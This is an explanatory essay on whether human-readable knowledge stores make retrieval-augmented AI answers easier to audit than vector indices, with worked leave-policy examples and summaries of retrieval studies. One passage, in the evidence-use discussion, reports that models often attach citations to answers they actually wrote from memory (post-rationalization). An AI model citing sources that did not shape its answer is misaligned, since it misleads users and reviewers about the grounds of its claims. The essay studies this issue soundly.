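# Whether human-readable knowledge stores make AI answers easier to check than vector indices

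## What does checking an AI answer involve, and what does a vector index hide?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches stored material when a question arrives, and a language model uses that material to answer. An office assistant that answers from the staff handbook usually works this way. A model without retrieval has only what it absorbed in training, which no one can look up and which goes out of date. With retrieval, a person can at least read the passages the model received and judge whether they support the answer.

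How easily a person can check an AI answer may depend on the knowledge store behind it. The usual kind is a vector index, which a program searches by comparing lists of numbers. Other stores hold material that people can read and search themselves: plain text, tables, a knowledge graph (facts stored as labelled links between named things) or a compiled wiki (linked pages that a language model writes from source documents). People often argue that these readable stores make answers easier to check, but checking involves several tasks, and a vector index hinders some of them much more than others.

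### From document to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Each passage is a chunk, a piece of a document that a program can retrieve separately. A model then converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Together, the embeddings make up the vector index.

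The rest happens at the time of the question. A model embeds the question too, a search program ranks the chunks by how close their embeddings lie to the question's, and the k best chunks go to the language model along with the question. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a chunk. The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the products. The denominator treats the lists as arrows and divides by their lengths, so that only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

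Commercial services work the same way. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes a default of 800-token chunks (a token is a word or part of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours, and a search returns at most ten chunks unless the developer asks for more. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate chunk and sorts the candidates again. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) treats this step as crucial in legal and medical uses. Someone checking the answer then has to account for the reranker's score as well.

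The answer depends heavily on what the store holds. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a Wikipedia index from the matching year, it was right about 70% of the time. It was right 12% of the time with the 2018 index and questions about the 2016 holders, and 4% of the time with the 2016 index and questions about the 2018 holders.

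### Searching by words instead

The older method is lexical search, which looks for documents containing the words of the question. BM25 is the standard formula for ranking the matches. For each question word that a document contains, it multiplies two quantities, and the document's score is the sum of these products:

idf = log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

tf = f / (f + k₁(1 − b + b · L/A))

N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word, so idf is large for rare words. In the second quantity, f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average document length. Repetition of the word raises the score with diminishing returns, and greater document length lowers it. The constants k₁ and b are usually set to 1.2 and 0.75.

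BM25 fails when the question and the document use different words for the same thing. OpenAI's guide gives the example of the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" shares no words with it and scores 0% on a simple keyword measure, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40%. Cosine similarity correctly ranks the lunar landing sentence higher, at 65% to 28%.

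That advantage varies by task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their vector search with BM25, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, mostly about named people and things, BM25 scored slightly higher.

### The text is readable, the ranking is not

A vector index normally stores the original text beside each embedding, so people can read its contents even though the embeddings themselves are unreadable numbers. The sample reply in OpenAI's *Search vector store* reference page contains the file name, the author and date that the developer attached, a similarity score and the text of the chunk. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues counted it as a merit of RAG that its memory consisted of raw text. This made the memory "human-readable" and also "human-writable", since an editor could change the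 system's answers by changing the text.

With a vector index, a person can open the retrieved passage, compare it with the answer and trace it to a file, but gets no explanation of why that passage ranked above the others.

OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, has an "explain" function for both word and vector searches, so its documentation illustrates the contrast between them. The *Explain API* page gives the example of a word search for "computer". Two of the four documents contain the word, so its inverse document frequency (idf) is 0.693. The word occurs once in a document of average length, so its term frequency (tf) value is 0.455. Multiplying these gives the document's score, 0.315. Anyone can redo this calculation and see what would have changed the score.

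The vector search examples in OpenSearch's *k-NN query explain* page (from version 3.3 of the software) list the type of search and the distance measure. The explanation in the first example goes no further than the number −87.4, with the note "rawScore, returned from FAISS library", which refers to the program that compares the vectors.

Anyone with the two embeddings can multiply them out and see how much each position contributed to the score. But position 412 of an embedding does not stand for a concept such as "annual leave" or "is recent" the way a BM25 term stands for a word. *IMRNNs* (2026), which proposes a more interpretable vector search, states that users cannot see which dimensions of meaning drive a given score. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, add that a checker can confirm that the answer appears in the retrieved chunks but cannot find out why competing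 chunks were left out.

Embeddings can be partly read with extra tools, however. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a short list of active "concepts", and had a language model describe each concept in words. When people saw these descriptions for a question and two passages, they picked the same passage as the search model more than 90% of the time. The translation loses some information, since searching with embeddings rebuilt from the concepts kept only about 80% of the original ranking quality on the main test set. It also requires an extra model, trained for each embedding model, that an ordinary vector index doesn't include.

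### An out-of-date answer with a good citation

Suppose an employee asks, "How many days of leave can I carry over?" and the store holds two rules. Each embedding in this example has two numbers, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question: "How many days of leave can I carry over?" | (0.8, 0.6) | |
| 2025 rule: "Staff may carry over five days" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
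| 2026 rule: "From January 2026 staff may carry over three days" | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |

All three arrows have length 1, so the division changes nothing. With k = 1, the model receives only the 2025 rule, answers "five days" and cites that rule. The employee opens the citation and finds a sentence that matches the answer exactly. The answer is out of date, but nothing the employee can see shows this.

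An employee would only find the 2026 rule, in second place, if they already doubted the answer and asked for more results. Even then, the scores of 0.96 and 0.80 wouldn't show why the rules were ranked in that order. With k = 2, the model receives both rules and can at least use the date in the second.

The numbers are invented, but the failure is common. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes nearly the same case, in which a policy is amended from "30 days" to "60 days" and the question is almost equally similar to both versions. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) found that statements contradicting a stored fact had an average similarity to it of 0.812, compared with 0.800 for statements that merely reworded it. Changing one number in a sentence is a smaller edit than rephrasing it, so similarity cannot distinguish an update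 from a repetition. Yadav sells a memory product and the sample was 98 short pairs, so the gap of 0.012 means little, but the heavy overlap between the two groups is useful evidence.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) is a larger test that uses 892 facts from the public database Wikidata. Each fact, such as a cyclist's team or a politician's office, changed between 2010 and 2020, and each question asked for the current value. On the 468 facts held back for testing, cosine search ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time.

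BM25 did so 59.2% of the time, so word search doesn't reliably solve the problem. The leave rules show why. Both contain the same three words from the question ("carry", "over" and "days") once each, so in a store with only these two rules, BM25 can separate them only by length. The 2025 rule has six words and scores 0.27, while the 2026 rule has nine and scores 0.23. The old rule ranks first again, but this time a person who reads the score breakdown can see that it did so because it was shorter, and that dates played no part.

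Sending more chunks helps only if the model can tell the versions apart. Murshed gave two open-weight models, neither of them a current leader, the top five results from a store. The store nearly always ranked the current fact first, but the results also included old versions. Without dates, the models answered 32.7% and 68.4% of the questions correctly. When each statement showed its year, they answered 98.3% and 95.7% correctly. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents also caused a model to give wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly without retrieval.

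Engineers can fix much of this without giving up vectors. OpenAI's service lets a developer restrict a search to a range of dates. *VersionRAG* (2025), a system that indexes the versions of a document and the changes between them, beat ordinary retrieval by 27 to 54 percentage points on questions about software documentation. So a vector index need not return the wrong rule, but when it does, its scores give a checker very little help.

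### Five checks, and the one that a vector index obstructs

The employee who opened the citation made one check, and the answer passed it. There are at least five to make.

| Check | Question | The leave answer with k = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Is the original document right, and does it still apply? | Fails: a newer rule has replaced it |
| Source fidelity | Does the stored item match the original document? | Passes: the chunk is a copy |
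| Selection | Why did this item reach the model, and what stayed out? | Fails: the 2026 rule stayed out |
| Citation support | Does the claim follow from the item it cites? | Passes |
| Evidence use | Did the item influence the answer? | Unknown |

Other sources divide the checks differently. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, runs seven checks on a RAG system, including whether a complete set of evidence reached the model, whether the documents were current on the date of the decision, and whether the citations exist and support the answer. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) treats faithfulness to the retrieved text as part of trustworthiness, and transparency as part of ethics. How the checks are grouped matters less than keeping them separate, because passing one is poor evidence of passing another.

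Of the five checks, a vector index by design obstructs only selection, which means checking why the system retrieved some passages and not others. The index ranks passages by numerical positions that have no readable labels, and passages below the cutoff don't appear with the answer.

No kind of store can settle whether a source is right. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) acknowledges that an answer can agree perfectly with its evidence and still be false because the evidence is false. An accurate source can also mislead. In *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu (2026) gives the example of a vendor's product comparison whose specifications are correct, which becomes a problem when the answer presents it as independent. A checker has to look outside the store to catch these problems, and an index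 can contribute at most a record of the source's author and date.

A vector index is fairly faithful to its sources, since a chunk is normally copied text, but copying does not preserve context. Tamang and colleagues studied a 780-page government financial report in which a figure's unit, lakh (100,000) or crore (10 million), appears in a header a median of 13 lines above it. When they cut the report into pieces of 800 characters, 67.4% of the pieces containing figures lost the unit. Converting the PDF to text had already introduced other errors, such as changing an interest rate of 11.00 to 1100. The embeddings caused neither problem, since a word search over the same pieces of converted text would have both.

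Checking whether a citation supports a claim requires only the claim and the cited passage, and a vector index supplies the passage. Comparing the two may be tedious, but the embeddings don't make it harder.

Evidence use is the least visible of the five, because a model can write an answer from memory and then attach whichever passage fits. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization and found that up to 57% of citations lacked a genuine link to the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the rate at roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The rate was no lower in search agents trained with reinforcement learning to answer correctly. On Natural Questions, the original RAG system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of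 the retrieved passages contained the answer. In the leave example, a model might say "five days" because five is a common allowance, and the citation would look the same. The model receives the same passage text whichever search found it, so replacing the vector index would not by itself show whether the model had used the passage.

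## How do readable stores work, and why should they help?

The four main kinds of readable store (text files, database tables, knowledge graphs and compiled wikis) differ in how much preparation they need before anyone asks a question. A folder of text files needs almost none, while a compiled wiki needs a language model to read every source and write pages about it.

### Text files and tables

OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools), keeps its memory in text files. The agent writes dated notes in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and links. OpenSkyNet's *Memory* page, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation, calls these files "the source of truth" because the model retains only what it has written to disk.

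An agent can search such a folder by listing every line that contains a phrase. For the leave question, a search for "carry over" would display both rules:

- leave-2025.md: "Staff may carry over five days"
- leave-2026.md: "From January 2026 staff may carry over three days"

Unlike a BM25 search that returns the top few results, this search has no ranking or cutoff. The results depend only on the phrase, so a checker knows the search would miss a rule about "unused holiday".

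A database table splits the same information into columns:

| days | valid_from | valid_to | source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2025-01-01 | 2025-12-31 | Handbook 2025 |
| 3 | 2026-01-01 | (empty) | Handbook 2026 |

Programs query tables in SQL, a language for stating which rows to return. This query asks for the rule in force on 1 March 2026:

```
SELECT days, source FROM leave_rules
WHERE valid_from <= '2026-03-01'
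  AND (valid_to IS NULL OR valid_to >= '2026-03-01')
```

The query returns one row, which lists three days and its source, the 2026 handbook. If the model left out the date conditions, the query would return both rows, and a checker who knows some SQL could see why. The text of the 2025 rule doesn't give an end date, so the table only works because someone entered one.

*Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026) describes a much larger store of this kind, built from one scholar's documents and conversations with AI assistants. It holds 110,183 conversation segments, each with a summary, a date, the people mentioned, and labels for its concepts and emotional tone. An agent first determines whether a question concerns a time, a theme, a feeling or some combination, and weights the search accordingly. A program translates the weighted request into SQL, though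 the agent can also write SQL itself. The database runs the query without a language model. If the results look poor, the agent can reformulate the request, up to fifteen times in the current version.

### Knowledge graphs

Building a knowledge graph means turning sentences into labelled links. Older systems used a separate model for each step, such as finding names or identifying relationships. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how one language model can now do most of these steps. The model reads a text and writes out the facts as links, often choosing the relationships from a fixed list. In many systems, an ordinary program then rejects links that break the rules, removes duplicates and merges different names for the same thing.

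The documentation of langchain-graphrag, a toolkit for building such graphs, gives an example. It starts with a sentence stating that Ratan Tata chaired Tata Group from 1991 to 2012 and that the group acquired Jaguar Land Rover. The sentence becomes two links:

- Ratan Tata → served_as_chairman → Tata Group
- Tata Group → acquired → Jaguar Land Rover

A program can find out what Tata's company acquired by starting at "Ratan Tata" and following both links. A person can read that path and compare each step with the sentence. The example's extracted items also include 1991 and 2012, but neither link uses them, so someone who saw only the links couldn't tell that the chairmanship had ended.

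The leave rules would need three links:

- 2025 rule → sets carry-over limit → five days
- 2026 rule → sets carry-over limit → three days
- 2026 rule → replaces → 2025 rule

A user could query the store for the carry-over limit set by a rule that no other rule replaces. The query would return three days, and could display the links it used. But neither sentence mentions the other rule, so the model or an editor has to infer the "replaces" link. Without that link, the query returns both limits.

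### Compiled wikis

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, proposed the compiled wiki in April 2026. *LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026) describes three layers. The bottom layer holds the source documents, which the model reads but never changes. The next layer holds the wiki pages, which the model writes and links to one another. The third layer is a separate file of instructions for how the model should organise the pages.

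When a new source arrives, the model summarises it, revises the pages it affects and adds an entry to a dated log. One source may change 10 to 15 pages. To answer a question, the model reads an index with a one-line summary of each page, opens the relevant pages and writes an answer with citations. It also periodically searches the wiki for contradictions and outdated claims.

Karpathy's text is a sketch for others to build on. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a full system built at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The system produced a wiki of 5,825 pages, plus 6,840 pages of source material, from 3,440 short passages. For each new passage, a language model selects up to five existing pages to update. A program then looks for faults such as broken links, and a language model compares the new claims with their sources.

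To answer a question, an agent searches the wiki with one tool and reads pages with another. One test question asked when the father of John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst, died. The agent searched for John V, opened his page and found a link to Ernest I with the note "father of John V". Ernest's page gave the date, 12 June 1516. Someone checking the answer can open the same pages in the same order.

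Checking a fact against its source takes more work. John V's page has six key facts and lists two source passages at the bottom, but nothing shows which passage supports which fact. Google's Open Knowledge Format, a set of conventions for wikis of this kind, addresses this problem. The first version, presented in *Introducing the Open Knowledge Format* (McVeety and Hormati, 2026), required only the page's type. Six weeks later, *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust* (McVeety and Hormati, 2026) introduced footnotes that tie individual claims to sources, and optional fields for who wrote a page, who verified it, whether it is still current and when it needs another check. McVeety and Hormati added these because an agent can write ten thousand pages overnight, leaving no person accountable for them.

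A wiki page on annual leave might read: "Staff may carry over three days from January 2026 (Handbook 2026). The limit was previously five days (Handbook 2025)." This is the most convenient of the four displays because it puts the answer, the change and both sources in one place, but it also depends most on the model that wrote it. If the model overlooked the 2026 handbook, the page would still give five days and correctly cite the 2025 handbook, leaving the employee no better off than with the vector index.

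In each of these stores, the employee gets the right answer because someone recorded when a rule applied or what replaced it, or because the search displayed both versions. A developer can also filter a vector index by date, so a fair comparison has to give both stores the same dates. Otherwise, readers will mistake the benefit of better records for a benefit of readability.

### Where the claim comes from

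Drexler (2021) made an early version of the claim in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, arguing that AI systems should write down what they learn in a shared store instead of keeping it all inside a model. He expected such systems to be more interpretable and reliable than "opaque, error-prone" foundation models, the large general-purpose models trained on vast amounts of data. His comparison was with knowledge kept inside a model, a problem that a vector index of text already avoids.

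Drexler proposed storing knowledge as "quasilinguistic neural representations", graphs in which embeddings replace words and links replace grammar, so his store would not consist of readable text either. His longer report, *QNRs* (2021), argues that natural language is a poor medium for neural networks because of its limited syntax and fixed vocabulary. He suggested that the graph structure could help separate meanings, which is a reason to expect some gain in interpretability. But a person would still need a translation of each embedding, and Drexler expected programs to search the store by similarity. His proposal therefore supports explicit structure much more than it supports doing without vectors.

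Karpathy's main argument for the wiki was that knowledge accumulates. With ordinary RAG, a model has to piece together the same documents again for every question, while a wiki keeps the result. He mentions citations and watches the pages change as the model edits them, but he doesn't claim that wikis are easier to audit than vector indices. The news site VentureBeat made that comparison, rating the auditability of vector databases as low ("Black Box") and that of Karpathy's wiki as high ("Direct Traceability"). Its reason was that a person can trace every claim in the wiki to a file and then read, edit or delete it, though people can also do this with the text in a vector index.

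Lacasse and colleagues make the boldest claim, that a person can establish "what was retrieved, by which query, weighted how, and why" for any answer MOSS has ever given. They say they know of no embedding-based memory system that allows this.

Much of that depends on keeping logs. A vector system could also record each query, the chunks it returned and their scores. The main difference is that it couldn't supply a readable reason for the scores. A SQL query supplies only part of the reason for a result, because it shows which conditions a row met but not why the agent chose those conditions and weights. Lacasse and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may formulate the same request differently another time.

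### The argument in premises

Put together, the case for readable stores runs as follows:

1. People can read what the store holds.
2. People can repeat the steps of a search.
3. People can locate an error and correct it.
4. Therefore, answers from a readable store are easier to check than answers from a vector index.

Premise 1 is true by design, at least for the few items behind any one answer. MOSS as a whole has roughly five million links, too many for anyone to read. But being readable gives these stores little advantage, because a vector index normally keeps the text of its chunks too.

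Premise 2 also holds by construction once the query exists, since the same query on the same data returns the same rows. In practice, a checker needs a log of the query and a copy of the data as it stood at the time. The checker may also need the date the query ran, because some queries depend on it. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Open Knowledge Format Adds Five Trust Signals* reproduces one of Google's example queries, which adds up a company's revenue for a year but counts only delivered orders that are at least 30 days old on the day it runs. If someone runs it for 2026 on 5 January 2027, it leaves out every order placed after 6 December, but if they run it in February, it includes them.

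With Google's format, a program can at least detect an improvised query by comparing the SQL that ran with the approved SQL. If they differ, the application does not display the number. McVeety and Hormati point out that an out-of-date definition can still pass this test.

A vector search is repeatable too, because the same embeddings and search method give the same ranking. But a person repeating a readable search can also understand the steps and experiment with them. An employee who deletes the date conditions from the leave query will see the old rule come back and know that those conditions had excluded it. This is the best reason to expect readable stores to help, and it applies to selection much more than to the other checks.

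Premise 3 follows partly from how the stores are built and partly depends on evidence. Correcting an error is easy in a text file or a table, and not much harder in a vector index, where a program replaces the chunk and computes a new embedding. A compiled wiki may need corrections on several pages. Finding the error is harder, because someone has to notice that a date or a link is missing. In a wiki, the checker also has to compare the answer with the page and then the page with its source. Karpathy expects upkeep to take almost no effort because the model does the work. A journalist at Platformer who built such a wiki found it extremely useful, but wrote that it needs "a fair degree of maintenance".

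Only tests with people can show whether a readable store makes answers easier to check, which should mean that people catch more wrong answers, or catch the same number in less time. Lacasse and colleagues describe about a year of use by one scholar, with no controlled comparison. Ming and colleagues do compare systems, but on the quality of their answers. On 500 questions that required combining several facts, their wiki scored 0.911 and a standard vector search scored 0.815, on a scale where 1 means every answer matched the reference. This is a good reason to use a wiki, but a store can produce fewer wrong answers without making the remaining ones easier to catch.

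The argument also assumes that the model used the items it displays, which none of the four designs guarantees.

### Many systems mix the two

Graph search often begins with embeddings. *Local Retriever*, a page in an online catalogue of graph search methods, describes the usual procedure, in which a program embeds the question, finds the things in the graph with the most similar embeddings and follows the links from there. According to the media company Bertelsmann, Microsoft's GraphRAG software finds its starting points by comparing the question with a description of each thing in the graph. A checker can read the path but can't easily tell why it started where it did. If the search for the leave question started at "parental leave" instead of "annual leave", every link after that could be correct and the answer would still be wrong.

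People tend to add embeddings to wikis as they grow. Karpathy found that an index page was enough for about 100 sources and hundreds of pages. For larger wikis, he suggests a search tool that combines BM25, vector search and reranking by a language model. Ming and colleagues search by page names, alternative names and tags before falling back on the page text, but they warn that finding the right pages may become harder once a wiki has tens of thousands.

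An agent can also search a vector index in several steps, writing a new query after each set of results. The queries are in plain words, so a checker can see what the agent was looking for, but not why the results were ranked as they were. Ming and colleagues tested an agent like this, with ordinary chunks in place of wiki pages, and it scored 0.844 on the same 500 questions.

Some designs keep both kinds of store. Barron (2025), in *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning*, builds a knowledge graph and a vector store from the same documents, keeps them synchronised and chooses whichever search method seems suitable for each question. A person checking an answer first has to know which method the system used.

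A vector index can also be a disposable copy of readable files. In a comment under Karpathy's text, the user distorx describes a collection of about 7,500 Markdown notes. Every ten minutes a program updates a word index and a set of embeddings from the notes, and distorx can delete and rebuild both at any time. If the leave policy were in this collection, an employee could read the file and correct it, and the index would include the new version within minutes.

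## Can a reader tell why evidence was selected and what was missed?

To check how evidence was selected, a reader has to explain why some passages reached the model and others didn't. Readable searches should help, because a person can follow and repeat their steps. In August 2026, Tamang and colleagues tested such a search on the same 780-page government accounts whose units were lost when they split the text into chunks.

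### Searching the accounts without embeddings

READ is a set of four tools for an AI agent. One lists the files, another lists the headings with their line numbers, a third finds lines that contain a phrase, and the last displays up to 400 lines. The agent chooses a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it can answer, citing line numbers as evidence.

One question was about the difference between Gujarat's fiscal deficit and its revenue surplus in 2024–25. The accounts include both figures, 47 lines apart, but not the difference. A single embedding search returned the surplus without the deficit, so the model declined to answer. The READ agent searched for "Fiscal Deficit" and "Revenue Surplus", looked for the statement that contained them, read lines 365 to 450 and 1023 to 1120, and calculated the difference correctly.

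The full test had 51 questions about this one document, and every system used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the table, an answer counts as grounded if every figure in it appears in text the system retrieved or read.

| System | Correct | Grounded | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| READ | 58.8% | 58.0% | $0.058 |
| BM25 | 51.0% | 67.3% | $0.020 |
| Hybrid (BM25 and embeddings, then a reranker) | 29.4% | 72.0% | $0.022 |
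| Agent with a vector search tool | 27.5% | 42.6% | $0.050 |
| Embedding search | 15.7% | 47.9% | $0.023 |

Embedding search reached 35.3% when it returned 16 chunks instead of 8, still 23.5 points behind READ. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons).

The agent with the vector tool could search as often as the READ agent, so repeated searching alone cannot explain READ's lead over it. But the vector agent couldn't open a range of lines, so the lead could come from word search or from freer reading. When BM25 and embedding search each searched the same chunks once and returned eight of them, BM25 got 51.0% of the questions right and embedding search got 15.7%. Matching words therefore seems to account for most of READ's lead on this document.

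It isn't clear that READ adds anything to BM25. READ alone was right on 13 questions and BM25 alone on 9. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. READ also cost nearly three times as much. Its accuracy rose to 66.7% when the researchers either removed the list of headings or made its word search strictly literal, though chance could explain these increases too.

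The accounts suit word search unusually well. About 87% of the lines are table rows, many of the figures look alike, and a typical question names the row that holds the answer. On questions whose answer was one printed figure, READ scored 70.8% and embedding search 12.5%. On the six questions about the document's structure, both scored 50%.

The researchers wrote the questions and work for TwoSpoon, which funded the study. On the first 25 questions, no two systems differed significantly. The researchers then added questions about wide tables and later pages, knowing that both were hard for chunk-based search, and the score for embedding search fell from 24.0% to 15.7%. They had a good reason to add these questions, since at one stage 31 of 36 questions drew on pages 2 to 18. Still, they say readers should treat the result as "sought and found".

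### What a repeated search establishes

Tamang and colleagues argue that READ can be audited because its tools are deterministic, so the same request on the same text always gives the same result. They also published the line numbers of the text each system showed the model for every question. Anyone who downloads and converts the accounts can read the same text the model was given. A reviewer can open lines 365 to 450, find both figures and redo the subtraction.

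As with the SQL queries in MOSS, a reader who repeats the searches can't tell why the model chose those search words, and it might choose others next time. Even the embedding set-up, in which the model only wrote the answer, scored 15.7% in one run and 17.6% in another. The researchers attribute the difference to variation in the model. With READ, the model also made an average of 4.8 tool calls per question, and it could make different ones in a second run.

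The published records cover both the word-search and embedding runs, so a reviewer can find out what the model saw in either. Tamang and colleagues ran their embedding model on their own machine because a hosted service might change its model during the study. Word search also lets the reviewer see why each result was returned.

READ's answers were less well grounded than those of BM25 and the hybrid, despite its greater visibility. Tamang and colleagues suggest that a system that reads more has more chances to state a figure its text doesn't contain. This explanation is not very convincing, because more text also contains more figures that an answer could match.

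The measure may be part of the problem. It fails an answer that gives a correctly calculated difference if that figure doesn't appear on any page, and it passes a refusal that contains no figures. READ refused to answer one answerable question, BM25 seven and the hybrid twelve. But refusals don't explain everything, because 11 of READ's 21 wrong answers contained figures missing from the retrieved text, compared with 8 of BM25's 25. A program can catch such figures for any of these systems, whether or not anyone understands how the search ranked its results.

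### Why something is missing

When a word search returns every match, a reviewer can tell that the phrase appears nowhere else in the document. READ's search tool stops at 25 matches by default and found only two for "Fiscal Deficit", so no other line contains the phrase. When BM25 or embedding search returns only its top eight chunks, the reviewer can't see what was in the chunks ranked below them.

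The agent opened two passages totaling 184 lines, about 1% of the accounts. For the rest, the log shows only which lines contain the phrases the agent searched for. If a later page corrected the deficit under another name, these searches would miss it.

A word search that finds nothing proves that the stored text doesn't contain that phrase, but the text may still contain the fact in another form. A literal search for "48964.89" fails because the accounts print the figure as 48,964.89, so READ ignores commas when it compares numbers. Synonyms are harder to handle, as in Park and colleagues' example of a question about the "womb" whose answer is in a passage about the "uterus".

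They also measured how often this happens in MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions and passages. For 988 of 6,980 questions, or about 14%, BM25 left the right passage out of its first 1,000 results. Embedding search found some of these passages but ranked them much lower than usual. For these questions, a reviewer could understand all 1,000 BM25 results and still not know that the answer existed.

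A failed search is weaker evidence that a fact is missing when the source could have expressed the fact in many ways. If the text is clean, a failed search for an invoice number is nearly conclusive, but a failed search for an everyday word proves much less because the source may use a synonym. If a log shows that the agent searched only for "womb", a reviewer who thinks of "uterus" can search for that too.

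A reviewer who suspects a search missed a passage can look up its rank in either a BM25 or a vector index, but only the BM25 index also shows which of the question's words the passage lacks.

Word search also didn't make the model reliably recognise when an answer was missing. Five of the 51 questions had no answer in the accounts. The model still answered two of them when using READ, two when using BM25 and four when using embedding search. The agent with the vector tool declined all five, but it also declined eight questions that had answers. Five questions are too few to rank the systems on this.

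### Word search and vector search on other material

The advantage of word search in the Gujarat accounts doesn't carry over to every collection. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a sample of 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. An agent using BM25, which ranks documents by matching words, answered 32% correctly, and the same agent using embeddings answered 45%. An agent that could only search for words and read files scored 61%, and one with a full set of command-line tools scored 73%.

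The agent that scored 73% gave more correct answers than the agent using embeddings, but only 28.0% of the relevant documents appeared at any point in its work, compared with 56.7% for the embedding agent. It tended to find one useful document and examine it closely. A reviewer would therefore see less of the evidence that might support or contradict its answers.

On all 830 questions, a stronger model scored 80.0% with command-line tools and 69.0% with vector search. The vector agent failed 176 questions that the command-line agent got right. In 142 of these, the vector agent had found at least one relevant document, and in 59 it had found all of them. A perfect explanation of the search ranking would therefore not have revealed what went wrong in many of these cases.

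Logs also get longer as collections grow. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, the agent's average tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9, and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, the agent averaged 122.4 calls per question and got 37.5% right. A reviewer could repeat all of those calls, but it would be tedious.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared vector search with grep, a standard command that lists the lines matching a pattern, on 116 questions about long chat histories. The comparison covered ten pairings of a model with an agent program. When the search results went straight to the model, grep scored higher in all ten pairings, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When the results went into a file that the model had to open, vector search scored higher in five of the ten. How the program delivered the results therefore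 mattered about as much as the search method.

Two details make these results harder to interpret. One agent program, Chronos, gives the model 15 vector search results before it starts, so a person auditing its grep runs would still have to account for a vector ranking. Sen and colleagues also repeated the test in a second experiment, using the full chat histories, and got very different scores. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code program scored 94.0% with grep, compared with 76.7% the first time. They don't explain this gap, which is larger than most of the differences they found between grep and vector search.

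*Keyword search is all you need* (2026) makes a more modest claim in its subtitle, that a keyword-searching agent can match ordinary RAG. Its agent could revise its search words after each attempt, while the vector pipeline returned at most five chunks. This design can't separate the effect of keyword search from the effect of extra attempts. The READ study included a vector agent to separate these effects.

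### Making embeddings readable

Researchers have also tried at least four methods that keep embeddings and translate them into readable explanations.

*Sparse word-based embeddings.* SPLADE, the best-known family of these models, gives a text a weight for each word in a fixed vocabulary. Most weights are zero, but a model can give weight to words that the text doesn't contain, such as "womb" for a passage about the uterus. The search program multiplies and adds the weights as in ordinary vector search, but each position stands for a word, so a reviewer can see how much each word contributed, as with BM25. On the 988 difficult questions, SPLADE found some of the passages that BM25 missed, although ordinary embeddings did better. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that ordinary embedding models already contain something like a vocabulary, which a program can extract and search with BM25.

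However, the words are not always informative. *Understanding Wacky Weights* (Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff, 2026) describes an earlier finding that SPLADE expanded the query "androgen receptor define" with "is" (weight 70), a comma (68) and "the" (56). The paper introduces a score for such oddities, which is high when a word the model added is unimportant in the documents it retrieves. Removing the oddest words hurt search mainly on material similar to the training data, which suggests that the model uses them to encode patterns it learned there. A reviewer can therefore recalculate a document's relevance score exactly and see that a comma raised it, but not why the comma mattered.

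Polyakov and colleagues found fewer odd words in models with stricter limits on the number of active words, and more in models with larger vocabularies.

*IMRNNs* adds two small networks that adjust the embeddings of the question and the documents before the search program compares them. To describe an adjustment in words, it looks for words whose embeddings point in the same direction. For the question "What currency is used in Mexico?", the adjustment lowered the similarity of an irrelevant passage about weather websites from 0.39 to 0.05, and the closest words were "Raining", "Innate" and "Sky". For a relevant passage, the similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.87, and the closest words were "Airport", "Peso" and "Mexico".

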